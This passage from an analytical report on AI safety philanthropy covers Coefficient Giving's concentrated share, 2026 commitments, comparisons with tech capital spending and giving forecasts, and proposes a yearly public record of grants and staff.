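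Coefficient accounts for more than half of the compiled total in every year. It supplied 57 per cent of the January 2025 overview's total for 2024 and 72 per cent of Manifund's total for 2025, and Manifund expects it to supply 54 to 56 per cent in 2026, depending on the edition. The lower share for 2026 isn't good evidence that funding has become more diverse, because much of the other funders' money for that year consists of plans and targets. If Coefficient had given a fifth less in 2025, the other funders in Manifund's table would have had to give about 50 per cent more to keep the total the same.

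Because funding is this concentrated, a trend for the field partly reflects one couple's plans. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* said that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders need to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Coefficient Giving increased its giving across all causes by over 50 per cent in 2025, to over $1 billion. On these rounded figures, AI safety's share rose from about a quarter to about 35 per cent. If the share had stayed at a quarter, AI safety giving would have grown by roughly $80 million instead of $183 million, so a bit under half of the increase came from a larger budget and the rest from a shift towards AI safety.

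Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more donors are joining Coefficient Giving all the time. Donors other than her and Moskovitz supplied roughly a fifth of the money it directed in 2025. The money now comes from a wider range of donors, but the same grantmakers still advise on where it goes. Coefficient itself called for other funders to enter the field in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

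Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026. Adding the $108 million base of the Resolution grant, announced in July, gives $460 million, 31 per cent more than in all of 2025. The public database lists another $287 million in grants, but some of these may already be in the August figure, so the documented total is between $460 million and $747 million. Late records should mostly raise it, so Coefficient's commitments very likely grew again in 2026. Whether they reached the expected $1 billion will be clear only when the 2026 records are complete, in late 2027.

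Coefficient's overall spending can't settle the question sooner. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. But its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith in late summer that it had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025, which would put it past $2 billion months before the year ended. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) describes a July gift that made up a large part of that money and may be a one-off. The doubled total therefore includes money for bed nets and vaccines, and can't be read as growth in AI safety funding.

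Several of the largest 2026 awards cover two or three years, so a fall in commitments in 2027 wouldn't by itself show neglect. To tell whether support has really fallen, an estimator would need data on the recipients' spending, their staff numbers, and any awards replacing those about to expire.

### Growth compared with AI investment

Some people care less about the amount of safety funding than about whether it keeps pace with AI development. One comparison is with capital spending, the money companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $240 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds.

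Giving by the four-funder panel grew slightly faster than the companies' capital spending, from about $1.02 per $1,000 of that spending in 2024 to $1.12 in 2025. The difference is well within the likely error, so safety philanthropy seems to have roughly kept pace that year.

The result is quite different without Coefficient. The other three funders gave 26 per cent more money in 2025, but their giving fell from about 32 cents to 24 cents per $1,000 because the total it is measured against grew faster. More money can pay for more researchers even as each has more AI development to keep up with.

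The apparent trend also depends on what safety spending is compared with. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a safety programme that doubled over that year would have shrunk by almost half relative to the bill. Capital spending is a broader measure, since much of it serves ordinary cloud customers and the equipment lasts for years. Neither comparison includes the companies' own safety teams, which may have grown faster or slower than philanthropy. An estimator should therefore publish the absolute amounts first and show any ratio separately.

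### Forecasts of new giving

Forecasts for the next few years are much larger than anything in the records. The projected $40 billion a year for American philanthropy comes from Berger's interview with Smith and is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 per cent of that each year, they would give $37 billion.

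The figure covers every cause, and it depends on the listings, share prices, and how quickly newly rich people decide to give. TNW called it a modelled projection, not a commitment, and Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" what the future would bring.

Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes report that roughly $300 billion could flow into philanthropy over "the next several years", which is $60 billion a year over five years or $30 billion a year over ten. Fortune puts total US giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion, so an extra $40 billion would raise the total by about 6 per cent.

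If 1 per cent of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, nearly as much as the four-funder panel gave in 2025. At 10 per cent, it would receive $4 billion. Nobody has evidence for either share. Forecasts belong in a separate series, each with its date and conditions, and should stay there after the year ends so that people can check their accuracy. If an estimator replaces a forecast of $1 billion with a recorded $700 million, the chart shouldn't show a cut of $300 million.

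### A yearly record

The field could avoid many of these problems with one modest public record. The version below borrows the OECD's purpose codes, IHME's tracing of money from source to recipient, and the G-FINDER survey's practice of checking funders' reports against recipients'.

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Original funder, intermediary and recipient | Link transfers and count the money once |
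| Purpose code | Narrow, broad only, other or unallocable |
| Amount | Original currency, with conditional money and in-kind support in separate columns |
| Commitment date and term | Keep the date of the decision and the months the grant covers |
| Payments | Amount paid or returned in each calendar year |
| Staff | Recipient's FTE on 1 January, divided into research, policy and support |
| Status | Recorded, estimated or forecast, with the date of the last change |

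Some funders and recipients already publish most of the grant fields. Good Ventures offers a downloadable list with each grant's recipient, topic, award date and amount. The Packard Foundation also gives each grant's length in months and a sentence on its purpose. Epoch AI publishes similar information about the grants it receives, and marks $600,000 of its money from Coefficient as a budget for computing. The main addition is the staff field, which would replace the back-projected numbers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* with employers' own figures for each year.

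The keeper should publish every December, covering the previous calendar year, and mark anything newer as preliminary. Each edition should restate all earlier years in the latest prices and under the current rules. A short table should show how much of each revision came from late grants, corrected amounts, changed purpose codes and inflation. The old editions should stay available so that readers can see the earlier values. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, by contrast, notes that the funder updated the grant amount in May 2025 but doesn't give the earlier amount, so a reader can't tell how much it changed.

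Manifund's Trace is the most practical place to keep such a record. *Announcing Trace* reports that it launched with over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003. Anyone can download the data or submit a correction, and the site marks which figures are estimates. Manifund also publishes the code and the date it last updated each source. Trace's main weaknesses are that AI assigns the cause labels and that Manifund is itself a funder in the field. An outside reviewer could check the labels on the largest grants, where a mistake would matter most.

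Two other projects could help. The *EA Grants Database* is easy to maintain because a script updates it in seconds, but the script can collect only what funders already publish. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes profiles that organisations can claim and update, including how long their money will last. It says that much of this information is now in private emails and chat channels. Asking for FTE and grant terms on the same form would add little work.

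The cost is modest, but someone has to fund the work. EA Funds stopped writing detailed reports on its grants because they took too much of its fund managers' time, as *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains. Checking 4,500 purpose codes at five minutes each would take about 375 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Later years would take much less. Even a permanent employee at $200,000 a year would cost less than 0.05 per cent of what the four-funder panel gave in 2025.

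Privacy is a harder objection. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked whether the fund should ever insist on publishing a grant for accountability, given that 52 recipients had stayed anonymous. Another replied that some people may not want a public link to effective altruism or existential risk, especially for a fairly small grant. That concern is fair, and requiring publication could drive away researchers the field would like to attract.

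A funder could contribute to a yearly record without naming the recipients of its private grants. It could report the number and total value of these grants for each purpose code, combining codes where a total would identify a recipient. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average of about $43,000 a grant, 52 anonymous grants would total roughly $2.2 million, so leaving out their details would hardly affect the trend. Coefficient's unpublished grants could matter far more, and a single yearly total for them would improve the record more than naming all 52 recipients would.
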